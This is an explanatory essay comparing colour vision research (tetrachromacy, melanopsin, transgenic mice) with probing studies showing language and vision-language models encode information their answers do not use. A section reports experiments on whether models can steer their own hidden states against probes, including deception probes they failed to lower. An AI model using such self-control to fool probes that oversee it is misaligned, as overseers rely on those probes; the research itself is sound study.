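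Even this imperfect targeting took the observers outside the natural range of colours. All five saw an extraordinarily saturated blue-green, which the researchers named "olo". A matching test supported their descriptions, since every observer had to add white to olo before it matched nearly pure light of 501 to 512 nm, the most saturated light of that hue. When the researchers deliberately aimed the light two cones off target, observers saw the ordinary colour of the laser. This control is similar to steering in a random direction, because the amount of light stayed the same and only its distribution among the cones changed.

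The observers' visual systems responded to a pattern of cone signals that no ordinary light can produce. Similarly, steering can show that a network's later layers respond to a hidden state that no prompt produces. But olo, the colour the observers saw, did not add a fourth dimension to their colour vision. They could still match it by adjusting three quantities: the wavelength of the comparison light, its intensity, and the amount of white they added to olo.

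## Correct answers inside a model that its output does not give

When a model answers a question wrongly, it may lack the information it needs, or it may have the information and output something else. The answer can look the same in both cases, so researchers distinguish them by comparing the model's answers with what they can extract from its hidden states on the same questions.

### Measuring knowledge by ranking answers

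Gekhman and colleagues, whose question about the Volvo B58 appeared earlier, made this comparison for facts. They consider a single printed answer a poor measure of knowledge, because it depends on how the model picks its words and on how someone phrased the question. They define knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones. Given a method that assigns every candidate answer a score,

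K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the question is who wrote a certain novel, and the author is Ann Reed. The names and numbers here are invented.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability that the model prints it | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
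| Tom Hale | no | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| Ann Reed | yes | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| Ruth Cole | no | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Ian Moss | no | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| A. Reed | yes | 0.01 | 0.4 |

Two correct and three incorrect answers make six pairs. "Ann Reed" has a higher printing probability than two of the wrong names, and "A. Reed" has a higher probability than none, so K is 2/6, or 0.33. The probe ranks "Ann Reed" above all three and "A. Reed" above two, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. K* is 0 in both columns because "Tom Hale" ranks above "A. Reed". If the probe had given "A. Reed" a score of 0.6, K and K* would both be 1.

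A model therefore has a separate K for each scoring method. External methods may use only the probabilities the model assigns to words, while internal methods may also use hidden states. Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has hidden knowledge if an internal method has a higher average K than every external one, by a statistically significant margin.

They tried three external methods. Two used the probability that the model would print the whole answer, with and without an adjustment for its length. For the third, called P(True), they showed the model the question with a candidate answer, asked whether the candidate was correct, and recorded the probability of a yes. The internal method was the linear probe described earlier, which scores each candidate from the hidden state.

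The researchers gave Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 test questions, which asked whom a person married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician or who wrote a book. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers at random from the model and added its greedy answer, produced by taking the most likely word at every step. The dataset's own answer was missing from these for 64 per cent of questions, so they added it. Another language model marked the answers, and a manual check of 1,080 verdicts put its accuracy above 99 per cent.

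The probe had the highest average K for all 12 combinations of model and question type. It exceeded the best external method by 40 per cent on average, by 57 per cent for Gemma and by 14 per cent for Llama. These are relative differences, so a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as 40 per cent.

For the Volvo question, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, probably because B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. P(True) gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980. The probe ranked both correct answers highest, with 0.465 for "Volvo Buses", 0.080 for "Volvo" and 0.065 for "BMW Group". Its K was 1, against 0.625 for P(True). But all the probe's scores were below 0.5, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would have rejected every candidate.

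For 56 per cent of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. The researchers then added the true answer to the candidates. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the true answer above every incorrect one, although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2 per cent when they counted only cases where the model also gave the true answer a probability below 0.01.

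The practical gain was smaller. Choosing the sample that the probe scored highest out of 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2 to 23.7 per cent. Perfect selection from the same samples would have given 44.3 per cent, so the probe often missed a correct answer that was available. When the candidates always included the true answer, selection by the probe gave 32.0 per cent.

### What the probe may have learned

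Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 2,000 labelled questions. If these had covered the test facts, the probe could have learned the answers from them instead of reading them from the model. The researchers therefore removed questions that appeared in both sets. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question. The probe's information about the Volvo B58 in particular must therefore have come from the model, but the probe could still have learned from its training what correct answers tend to look like.

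The probe might rely on how easy a question is for the model. That would not help it score well on K, because K compares answers to the same question. The researchers also trained the probe only on questions for which the model's greedy answer was correct, and paired each correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question. Otherwise most correct examples would have come from questions the model could answer and most incorrect ones from questions it could not, and the probe might have learned to recognise easy questions rather than correct answers.

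It is harder to rule out that the probe learned to prefer answers the model is likely to give, because every correct training example was a greedy answer and the incorrect ones were sampled with extra randomness. But a probe that had learned only this would rank answers roughly by the model's probability of giving them, and would hardly ever rank a never-sampled answer first.

The probe could also be responding to style. Every correct training example matched the dataset's wording exactly, while the incorrect ones were in the model's own wording. In the 9 per cent of questions with the most surprising result, the correct answer also came from the dataset and the incorrect ones from the model. Adding the dataset's answers to other questions as incorrect options would test this, since the probe should rank them low if it responds to correctness.

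The size of the gap also depends on how well researchers question the model. The definition requires the probe to beat every possible external method, and the study tried three. P(True) was the best of them in every case and is the reason Llama's gap is so small. The probe was trained on 2,000 questions, while the external methods had no such training. A classifier trained on the same questions but given only output probabilities would be a fairer comparison and could only narrow the gap, though a better internal method would widen it. The study also used one phrasing per question and models of at most 9 billion parameters.

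### Recognising an answer and producing one

It is hard to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051, but easy to check that 83 × 97 works. Someone who can do the check may not have known the factors beforehand.

The same applies to the probe, because its input includes the candidate. Gemma printed "BMW" from the question alone, whereas the hidden state that the probe scored highest existed only after someone had supplied "Volvo Buses". The probe's success shows that Gemma's processing separates correct answers from incorrect ones when it receives them, but not that "Volvo Buses" was in the hidden state from which Gemma printed "BMW". The arithmetic probe of Sun and colleagues is different because it predicted the digit from a state that the model had computed before anyone supplied an answer.

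P(True) also measures recognition, so it partly controls for the fact that recognising an answer is easier than producing one. This difference cannot explain the average gap of 40 per cent between the probe and the best external method, which was always P(True). It may explain much of the 9 per cent, where the probe recognises an answer that the model fails to produce. Gekhman and colleagues compare such cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

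This explanation does not work for most women with a fourth cone class, because the test with three lights requires only recognition and nearly all of these women still fail it at some settings.

### Predicting success without a solution

Some probes predict, before a model has written anything, whether it will succeed. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) gave 444 programming problems to Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, and recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt. A linear probe on these states predicted, with an AUROC of 0.881, whether the model's first program would pass its tests.

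Longer prompts tend to describe harder problems, and a classifier given only the prompt's length had an AUROC of 0.657. To remove this cue, Di Cicco fitted a straight line relating each number in the hidden state to prompt length, subtracted the line's prediction and trained the probe on the remainder. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842, so most of the signal was not a linear effect of length.

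Predictions of whether the model will pass or fail could still come from other signs of difficulty. The problems range from easy to hard, and a hidden state may reflect the topic or how closely a problem resembles common exercises. A person can often tell that a crossword clue is too hard without knowing the answer. Each prediction also carries at most one bit of information, far too little to specify a program. Qwen's later attempts give little sign of hidden solutions either. It failed 266 problems at first and solved only 20 of them within four more attempts, even though it received its previous program and the error messages each time.

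A probe like this could help people decide when to trust a model, but it is weak evidence that the model has an answer it does not give. Ranking the answers to a single question is better evidence, because the question's difficulty is the same for all of them.

### A correct value that loses to a rival

Karim and colleagues put the answer in the prompt so that missing knowledge could not explain a wrong answer. As in the earlier example with "apple" and "banana", the prompt assigned a word to each of two keys and then asked for the first key's word. Filler between the assignments and the question repeated the wrong word 12 times. In a second task, the prompt gave a single key several values in sequence, and the model had to give the first one. There were about 50 candidate words, so a guess would be right about 2 per cent of the time. Karim and colleagues call a wrong answer in such a task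 a procedural hallucination.

A linear probe was trained on half of 800 trials and tested on the other half. The test counted only trials where the model had printed a wrong candidate. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B with a probe on the last layer.

| Task | Length of each filler passage (tokens) | Model correct (%) | Probe correct when the model chose a wrong candidate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
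| Two keys | 256 | 20.0 | 73.9 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
| One key, several values | 256 | 6.9 | 35.4 |
| One key, several values | 512 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

The probe beat chance in all four conditions, and 73.9 per cent was its highest score. In the condition with that score, a probe on the input embeddings scored 1.9 per cent and one halfway through the network scored 8.3 per cent, so the correct value became decodable at the final position only in the later layers.

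Karim and colleagues compare available information with used information to argue that the value was present but not used. The available information is I(V; H), the mutual information between the correct value V and the final hidden state H. The used information is I(V; Y), where Y is the candidate the model ranks highest. By the data-processing inequality, the used information cannot exceed the available information. If a probe's guesses carry more information about V than Y does, some of the available information did not reach the answer.

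They estimate both from error rates. With M equally likely candidates and an error rate of ε, Fano's inequality guarantees at least

log₂ M − h(ε) − ε log₂(M − 1)

bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of an event with probability ε. For 50 candidates the maximum is 5.64 bits. The model preferred the correct candidate in 25.5 per cent of trials, which gives at least 0.64 bits. The probe's 73.9 per cent gives 3.35 bits, although Karim and colleagues treat this as a rough guide because it covers only the model's errors.

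This argument has a gap because the 0.64 bits are a minimum, and showing that the model used less information than was available would require a maximum. A model that always swapped "apple" and "banana" would be wrong every time, yet its answers would fully reveal the correct ones. Qwen's errors probably do not follow such a rule, since they often favour the more recent word, but the error rate alone cannot rule it out.

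Even so, Qwen's final matrix does respond to the correct value in some way. In another run of the two-key task with 256-token filler, the correct word's score averaged 1.81 below that of the highest-scoring alternative, or odds of about six to one against it. With 512 tokens the difference was 7.26, or odds of more than a thousand to one. A stronger signal seems to outweigh the correct value, as a strong L − M signal might outweigh the signal from L' cones in some carriers.

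Patching gives some idea of where this happens. Karim and colleagues took prompts on which models had failed and patched in activity from matching prompts with harmless filler. Patching the output of single attention blocks in late layers recovered up to 18 per cent of the correct word's lost advantage in a Qwen model, 23 per cent in a Llama model and 36 per cent in a Gemma model. They also conclude that late feed-forward blocks corrupt the answer, because patching these often reduced the advantage further. This is weak evidence, because the reduction means that the outputs from the harmless prompts favoured the correct word less than the outputs they replaced.

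Repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400 on the two-key task with 1,024 tokens of filler. This is a useful remedy, but it puts a fresh copy of the answer close to the question, so the result does not show that the model's hidden state contained the distant copy. Karim and colleagues describe controls that repeat irrelevant or incorrect assignments, but they report results only for repeating correct ones.

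### Image encoders that outperform the whole model

A vision-language model answers questions about images. Usually, an image encoder turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers, a projector converts these lists into a form a language model accepts, and the language model writes the answer. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared such models with their own encoders. They paired each of four encoders with the same language model, Vicuna, and kept the encoders' weights fixed, so each encoder computed the same numbers whether it was tested alone or as part of the full model.

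In one task, the first image has a dot on it and the second has four, labelled A to D. The model must say which of the four marks the same point as the first dot. To test the encoder alone, the researchers took its numbers for the patch under each dot and chose the option whose numbers had the highest cosine similarity to those of the first dot. This readout needs no training. Of the other tasks, only depth needed a trained readout. The table shows accuracy for the encoder DINOv2.

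| Task | Encoder alone (%) | Whole model (%) | Whole model, blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Same part of two similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
| Which object is closer | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

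In most of these tasks, the whole model did little or no better with the image than with a blank one. It also favoured much the same letters with both, which helps explain how its accuracy could fall below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four dots.

Fu and colleagues then applied their readouts to the image's hidden states at each later stage. The readouts mostly worked as well inside the language model as at the encoder, so the information was still there. Adding trainable prompts to the question helped very little. Training the language model on the tasks helped more than training the same number of weights in the encoder or the projector.

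These models come close to having a receptor without a readout. Matching a dot requires comparing the encoder's numbers for two patches. The information needed for this reaches the language model, just as the signal from L' cones reaches the later visual system of a weak tetrachromat. But the model either does not make the comparison or makes it without affecting the answer. The cosine readout makes the comparison from outside the model, like a physiologist comparing recordings from individual cones. It uses no labelled examples, so it cannot have learned the task from them.

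The readout does have another advantage, though, because the researchers gave it the dots' locations and specified what to compare. The whole model had to find the dots, read their labels and work out from the question that it should compare them, and it could fail at any of these steps.

### The gap in newer models

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, repeated the comparison on six newer models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3 families and made it fairer in two ways. Zhang applied a probe to the hidden state at the final position, which the model itself uses to produce its answer, so the probe had no information about where to look. Zhang also trained a small classifier to correct the model's own scores for A, B, C and D, so that a preference for one letter would not count as hidden knowledge.

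When asked to match abstract squiggles with exact copies, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41 per cent correctly, while the probe at the final position scored 64 per cent. A readout given the locations scored 100 per cent, but the copies were identical pixel for pixel, so it could have matched them from the raw images. Its perfect score is therefore weak evidence about the model. The 23-point gap between the model's answers and the final-position probe is a fairer measure, and correcting the letter scores reduced it by only about 2 points. Gaps of 15 to 25 points also remained in the other models, except for the smallest.

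With photographs, the gap between the probe and the corrected scores at the final position almost disappeared, and the probe never led by more than 2.6 points. Qwen3-VL-8B was right 77 per cent of the time when matching the same point in two views of a scene. The older models in Fu and colleagues' study scored 17 to 29 per cent on a similar task from the same image collection. When matching the same part of two different objects, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 44 per cent of the time and the probe 43 per cent. The readout given the locations did 14 to 26 points better than the probe on this task in the three models tested, so the information was in the image's hidden states but had not reached the final position.

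*VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that such gaps arise because models are good at matching things they have names for, such as a bicycle's pedal, and bad at matching things they don't. But Zhang found almost the same gap for squiggles as for shapes with names, because names improved the probe's results and the model's answers by similar amounts.

Zhang also changed the hidden state to test whether the model used the information the probe had found. Removing the probe's directions at the final position, or multiplying their contribution by two or four, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points in the two models tested. Changes to the same layer could affect the output, since adding a direction that promotes a particular letter switched about 3 per cent of the squiggle answers to that letter, against at most 0.4 per cent for random directions. The probe's signal therefore gives the right answer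 more often than the model does, but has almost no effect on the model's output. However, the edits covered only three directions in one layer, and the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

Other studies show that information can get lost at different stages, or be missing from the start. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) compares probes with written answers on photographs of common objects. A probe on the image encoder was 98.0 per cent accurate for both BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. A probe at the answering stage was 57.6 per cent accurate for BLIP-2 and 95.0 per cent for InstructBLIP, while their written answers scored 38.0 and 70.0 per cent. BLIP-2 therefore lost most of the information before the answer, while InstructBLIP still had it. The study also found that encoders often fail to capture how objects are arranged, so no readout could recover that information. In *LLMs Can Compensate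 for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the image features in three models and found that the language model largely recovered the lost performance.

Some depth errors look more like competition between signals. *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (Zou and Marttinen, 2026) used scenes in which an object's size or height in the picture wrongly suggested that it was closer. The models' answers shifted towards these cues, but the true depth order was still decodable when the answer was wrong. Strengthening the model's own depth signal corrected some answers, so later layers could respond to it.

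Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Unused*, estimated how common such errors are. They asked LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL about the colour, material or shape of objects in about 6,000 photographs. When a model answered wrongly, they used probes to test whether its hidden states contained evidence of both the object and the correct attribute. The probes found both in 84.4 per cent of LLaVA's errors and 70.0 per cent of Qwen's.

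Because probes make mistakes, they also calculated a lower bound. Let m be the share of errors in which the probes find no evidence, and m′ the same share after the researchers have added noise to the object in the image. They assume that when evidence is truly absent, the probes miss it at least as often as they do with the noise. If a share u of the errors truly lacks evidence, these errors alone contribute at least u × m′ to m, so u can be no larger than m/m′, and the share with evidence is at least

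1 − m/m′

For LLaVA, m is 15.6 per cent and m′ is about 69 per cent, which gives a lower bound of 77.5 per cent. The bound for Qwen is 61.0 per cent.

In both figures, evidence counts as unused whenever it is present and the answer is wrong, so they include errors in which the model responded to the evidence but something else outweighed it. Veikherman and colleagues tested the use of evidence more directly by increasing the attention weights from the words of the question to the object. This corrected 25.2 per cent of the errors for which the probes had found evidence, and 12 per cent of the rest. The difference suggests that the probes identify errors that better use of the image can fix. The corrections in the second group may have been luck, or the model may have had evidence that the probes missed.

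## Signals available for one task and not for another

Information that doesn't change one of a system's answers may still affect something else the system does. For example, besides rods and cones, everyone's retina contains a few thousand nerve cells that respond to light directly because they contain a pigment, melanopsin. Their signals help to control the size of the pupil and the body's daily rhythm. *Human trichromacy revisited* (Horiguchi, Winawer and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment by Tsujimura and colleagues that varied how strongly a light excited melanopsin while keeping its calculated effect on the cones constant. The observers did not see the changes, but their pupils responded to them. In that experiment, the signal was read out to control the pupil but apparently not to inform what the observers could report.

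### Detecting lights with a fourth pigment

Horiguchi and colleagues tested whether melanopsin also helps people see lights. Their display combined six light-emitting diodes of different colours into four adjustable primaries. Its average brightness was 2,060 candelas per square metre, far above the level of about 300 at which rods stop contributing much. The brightness mattered because rod pigment absorbs nearly the same wavelengths as melanopsin. Each trial had two one-second intervals, and the observer had to say which one contained a change in the light.

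With four primaries and only three cone classes, there is always some combination of changes to the primaries that leaves every cone response the same. Horiguchi and colleagues call this combination cone-silent. If people see only with their cones, it should be invisible.

The exact combination depends on the pigments in a person's eye, which are hard to measure. The researchers therefore measured the weakest change each observer could detect for hundreds of combinations of the primaries, and used these thresholds to estimate which combination would be invisible. They then checked whether any plausible pigment values would make that combination cone-silent. At the centre of gaze, where the retina has no melanopsin cells, such values existed for both observers tested. At 30 degrees to the side, they existed for none of the three observers, and the three-pigment model was least accurate for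 lights with a large cone-silent part. Horiguchi and colleagues conclude that a fourth pigment, probably melanopsin, affects which lights people can see there.

They call this tetrasensitivity, to distinguish it from four-dimensional colour vision. Suppose Z is the melanopsin response, and the three channels carry L + M + Z, L − M and S − (L + M). A light that raises Z by 2 without changing the cone responses raises the first channel by 2, so the observer can detect it. But a light that raises Z by 2, lowers L and M by 1 each and lowers S by 2 leaves all three channels unchanged. Such an observer uses four pigments to detect lights but needs only three adjustable lights to make a match, much like a weak tetrachromat. The experiment measured only detection, so it does not show how many dimensions of colour people see at the edge of their vision.

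Cones in the shadow of the retina's blood vessels are another possible source of the extra sensitivity. They receive filtered light, so a combination that is silent for other cones may not be silent for them. Zele, Feigl and colleagues (2018), in *Melanopsin photoreception contributes to human visual detection, temporal and colour processing*, made these cones less sensitive and still found a contribution from melanopsin. The contribution was weak, with thresholds more than ten times as high as those for red-green cone signals, and it could follow only about five changes per second. Horiguchi and colleagues' observers had also detected cone-silent lights flickering 40 times per second, so some of their sensitivity may have come from a source other than melanopsin.

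Melanopsin also seems to affect how bright a light looks. *Melanopsin-Based Brightness Discrimination in Mice and Humans* (2012) reports this effect but cautions that a signal can bias people's judgements without their perceiving it. In a related test by the same group, melanopsin did not help people to discriminate colours. Later experiments, reviewed in *Daylights with high melanopsin stimulation appear reddish in fovea* (2023), suggest that it can shift a light's appearance between reddish and greenish. Melanopsin could produce this shift through the ordinary L − M channel, so the shift would not require a fourth dimension of colour vision either.

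### Discriminating colours and describing them

Someone who can tell two lights apart may still be unable to explain how they differ. In *What is it like to be a tetrachromat?*, Newall (2025) asks what colours are seen by cDa29, the woman who picked out the red-green mixture at every setting. She might see finer gradations of familiar colours, so that the two lights look like slightly different oranges, or she might see at least one colour that other people have never seen. The philosopher C. L. Hardin thinks she is unlikely to see new colours, but he regrets that nobody asked her what her experience was like.

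Newall argues that cDa29 sees new colours. To most people, mixtures of red and green light form a continuous series from red through orange and yellow to green. For cDa29, none of these mixtures matches the pure 590 nm light. Because the series has no gaps, Newall concludes that what cDa29 sees must lie outside it, just as red and green lie outside the blues and yellows of a person with severe red-green colour blindness. The speed of cDa29's answers also suggests that the difference was obvious to her.

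But some familiar colours lie outside the series too. Pink is paler than anything in it, and one of the women who refused matches in the 1993 study complained that adding red made the mixture look "rather pink". S cones hardly respond to these lights, so an ordinary observer gets two cone signals from them and cDa29 gets three. Ordinary colour experience already has three dimensions, so her extra signal could change how pale the light looks, for example, without producing a new colour. Four independent signals across the whole spectrum would be harder to fit into familiar colours, but the test with lights covered only green to red.

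Alternatively, cDa29 might discriminate the lights without seeing any difference, as some people with brain damage respond correctly to things they say they cannot see. Newall rejects this because cDa29 could describe the disc as smooth, and because she and the experimenters would have noticed something so strange.

Her choice of words cannot show whether she sees new colours. People learn colour names from others, most of whom have three cone classes, so a woman who saw a new colour at 590 nm would still learn to call it orange or yellow. Newall uses this to explain why Concetta Antico and Maureen Seaberg, who both identify as tetrachromats, describe what they see in ordinary colour terms. But if they would use the same words either way, those words are not evidence that they see new colours. According to Jordan, cDa29 "had no idea" that her vision was unusual. She could make distinctions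 that other people could not, but had no way of telling this from her own experience.

### Scores from a model's own hidden states

Language models can also use a signal without being able to report it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One mechanism that contributed to its correct answer responds to sums near 92. When researchers asked the model how it had done the addition, it described steps that did not match its computation.

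Ji-An and colleagues studied such limits systematically using a method from neuroscience called neurofeedback. Equipment measures a person's brain activity and converts it into a score, shown, for example, as the size of a circle on a screen. The person tries to make the circle larger, often without knowing what it measures.

For a language model, the researchers choose a direction w at one layer. They run the model on a sentence about moral or immoral behaviour, average the hidden states over its tokens to get h̄, and compute

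a = w·h̄

The sentence gets the label 1 if a is above the median and 0 otherwise. The prompt contains up to 256 labelled sentences. The model's task is then to predict the label of a new sentence, write a sentence that would get a particular label, or shift its hidden states towards a particular label while processing a sentence that the researchers supply.

One of the directions came from a linear probe for moral acceptability. The others were principal components, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how much the hidden states vary along them. Llama 3.1 8B predicted labels better when given more examples. It did best on the moral direction, and better on high-ranking components than on low-ranking ones. A linear classifier with access to the hidden states did much better than the model on the same labels, so the model could report only part of what was decodable.

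Control showed a similar pattern. The model could influence the moral direction and the high-ranking components more easily than the rest, and the effects were much smaller when it could not choose the sentence. To measure how precise the control was, Ji-An and colleagues divided the effect on the target direction by the average effect on all the directions they measured. This ratio was above 1 on average for components ranked up to 32 and below 1 for those ranked 128 and 512. They infer that the model can control a space of between 32 and 128 dimensions, out of thousands in the hidden state. The estimate is rough because they tested only seven components. They also did not test whether the low-ranking components affect anything else the model does, so some may have no readout at all.

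### Inferring the score from the text

Success in these tasks is harder to interpret than failure. If the sentences with label 1 are about helping people and those with label 0 are about cheating, a reader with no access to the model can guess the rule and write another sentence about helping people. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) argue in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that the model may do the same. Having researchers supply the sentence does not fully solve the problem, because the model may prepare to write something kind before their words replace its own, and its hidden states could reflect that plan.

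They propose that a model has strict privileged access to a quantity if its internal states encode the quantity in a way the model can access, and an observer who sees only the input and output texts cannot reliably recover it. (Someone with a copy of the model could always compute the quantity, since the prompt determines the hidden states.) As an example of a report that fails this test, they cite Song and colleagues, who asked models to estimate their own temperature, the setting that controls how random their word choices are. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the models generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was, and a different model could guess the temperature just as well from the text.

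In an experiment published in September 2026, Aoki and colleagues told models to repeat one sentence for 50 turns while maximising a score, but didn't explain how the score was computed. The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. It rose with the probe's output in some sessions, fell as the output rose in others, and was random in the rest. If a model controlled its hidden states, the probe's output should end higher in the first group than in the second. The researchers also asked the models to judge the sentence, for example as positive or negative.

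Aoki and colleagues tested four Llama and Qwen models at five layers, making 120 comparisons across the two measures. After correction for the number of tests, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction, including 24 of the 40 for sentiment but only 8 of the 40 for truth. Qwen3-8B showed the difference in 19 of its 30 comparisons, and the larger Qwen3-32B in only 6 of 30. Every effect was smaller than half a standard deviation, or the equivalent for the yes-or-no judgements. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the models did not show reliable control, but note that failure on this task does not prove that a model lacks the ability. Chance should produce far fewer than 45 significant differences after such a correction, so the results suggest a weak and inconsistent effect rather than none.

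### Changing the writer and fixing the sentence

A month later, *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) separated the explanations more directly. One model, the writer, produced sentences and saw their scores. The scores came from the hidden states of the subject, which was either another model or the writer itself. The subject processed each sentence as if it had written the sentence. If access to its own hidden states helps a model choose sentences, it should do better with itself as the subject than another equally skilled writer does with the same subject.

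To predict how far an outsider would move the scores, they fitted the formula

expected movement = m + a + b

to the pairs of different models, where m is the average movement, a is the writer's skill and b is how easily the subject's scores move. Suppose that m is 5 points, a model's skill as a writer adds 8, and its scores as a subject move 2 points less than average. Its expected movement on itself is 11 points, so an actual movement of 15 would suggest an advantage of 4 from access to its own states.

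The study used 42 scores. Six came from probes for familiar concepts, and most of the others were chosen to be hard to guess from the text, such as scores along random directions among lower-ranking principal components. Each score was scaled so that 100 points separated the 1st and 99th percentiles of a reference set of sentences. Each session was matched with one that used random scores, to show how much the measurements would drift anyway.

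In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the same sentence at every turn, so a model could succeed only by changing how it processed that sentence. They compared sessions where the model had to raise the score with sessions where it had to lower it.

| Model | Movement of its own scores towards the goal when it writes freely (points) | Gap between raising and lowering with a fixed sentence (points) |
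|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 24 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 11 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not tested | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, OLMo-3.1-32B | within 1 of zero | within 0.2 of zero |

Gemma and Qwen3.5 moved other models' scores by about as much as their own, and no model did significantly better on itself than the formula predicted. They had apparently learned from the conversation which sentences raise a score, even one meant to be hard to guess. That can't explain the small gaps in the last column, because the text was the same in every turn. Baldelli and colleagues take these gaps as evidence of real control in three of the ten models they tested. The two Qwen models did equally well whether or not the instructions explained the score, while Gemma showed an effect only when they did. In further tests with probes for deception and other concepts, no model lowered its average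 score across the probes when instructed to.

These experiments support part of each earlier claim. Free writing makes a model's control over its hidden states look much greater than it is, as Aoki and colleagues suspected, but some models have a little control. Random scores may affect a model differently depending on its goal, so Gemma's gap, the smallest, is the least certain. The largest models tested had about 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

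### Naming the output

A system may also be able to read a signal that it cannot control. A person can name the colour of a light without being able to change how their cones respond to it, and a model might likewise report a property of its hidden states that it cannot change on request.

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) looks for the part of a hidden state that a model can put into words. Its method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change at one layer affects the model's scores for the current and later words, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The averaging picks out directions that make the model more likely to say a word generally, rather than only in one text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the reply.

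When these directions were suppressed, the model could still speak fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. Fluent speech can therefore use information that the lens does not identify as ready for report. The model may still be able to report some of that information, because the lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token.

A signal can affect one output and not another, so a claim about what a system can or cannot do with it has to specify the task. Most women with a fourth cone class can't pick out every red-green mixture, because no readout separates the extra signal well enough. In some of these women, though, the signal does have a readout for another task, since it can make a colour match fail when the background changes.

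## Whether a missing readout can be learned

No one has given a woman with four cone classes the extra opponent channel that her visual system may lack. But researchers have added a third cone class to the eyes of animals that had only two, and tested whether the brain came to use it. The same change happens naturally in some monkeys.

### Monkeys that inherit a third cone class

*Primate color vision* (Jacobs, 2008) explains why, in most New World monkeys (those native to the Americas), males have two cone classes and some females have three. These monkeys have an S pigment and, on the X chromosome, a single gene for a pigment that peaks at a longer wavelength. The gene typically comes in three versions, which in squirrel monkeys peak at about 535, 550 and 562 nm. A male has only one X chromosome, so all his longer-wavelength cones use the same version. If a female inherits two different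 versions, she has two classes of these cones, because each of her cells switches off one X chromosome, as in human carriers.

If the three versions are equally common, two-thirds of females will have two different copies. Jordan and colleagues give the same fraction for females that become functional trichromats. Their brothers have two cone classes and see colour in only two dimensions. Jordan and colleagues take the females' trichromacy as a sign that a new cone class may not need new neural machinery. But these females have three cone classes from the start, so their brains could organise around the third signal as they develop.

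These monkeys reliably gain a dimension of colour vision, but women with the same kind of inheritance almost never do. Part of the reason may be the size of the new signal. Suppose every cone's sensitivity is a bell curve with a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 40 nm. Two pigments that peak at 550 and 562 nm, the closest pair in squirrel monkeys, then differ by up to 0.18. L' and L are also 12 nm apart in cDa29, the woman who picked out the red-green mixture at every setting. But the comparison she needs is L' − (M + L)/2, which never exceeds 0.06, because a curve that lies between two others is close to their average. Even with good spacing, a woman's fourth cone class therefore adds a signal only about one-third the size of the one a monkey gains from its third class.

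### Mice with a human pigment

Like most mammals, mice have only two kinds of cone pigment. Jacobs and the geneticist Jeremy Nathans used mice to test whether a brain adapted to two pigments could use a third. They worked with mice in which a human L pigment gene had replaced the mouse M gene on one X chromosome. Females with one altered and one normal X chromosome had both M cones and L cones scattered across the retina.

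*Genetic Modification Enables Mice to See New Colors* (2007), a news release from the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes the test. A mouse faced three panels and got a drop of soymilk for choosing the one that differed in colour or intensity. The researchers selected females with roughly equal numbers of M and L cones and ran tens of thousands of trials. The altered mice chose correctly 80 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for normal mice, the rate expected from guessing.

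The release calls the result a "nearly instantaneous upgrade" in colour vision. That is reasonable on the timescale of evolution, because natural selection had not adapted the brain to the new pigment. But the individual mice needed thousands of training trials, according to Phillips in *New clues to why we see red*. Two of the altered females never learned to tell red from green, and both had a lopsided ratio of M to L cones. Jacobs thought this might explain their failure.

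Some of the training must have gone into teaching the mice what to do for a reward. Training alone did not create the ability, because normal mice stayed at chance. But it may also have helped the altered mice's brains to separate the M and L signals. Researchers could test this by counting how many trials mice need to learn the same task with lights that any mouse can distinguish. If altered mice needed no more trials to learn it with red and green lights, their brains could probably separate the signals before training.

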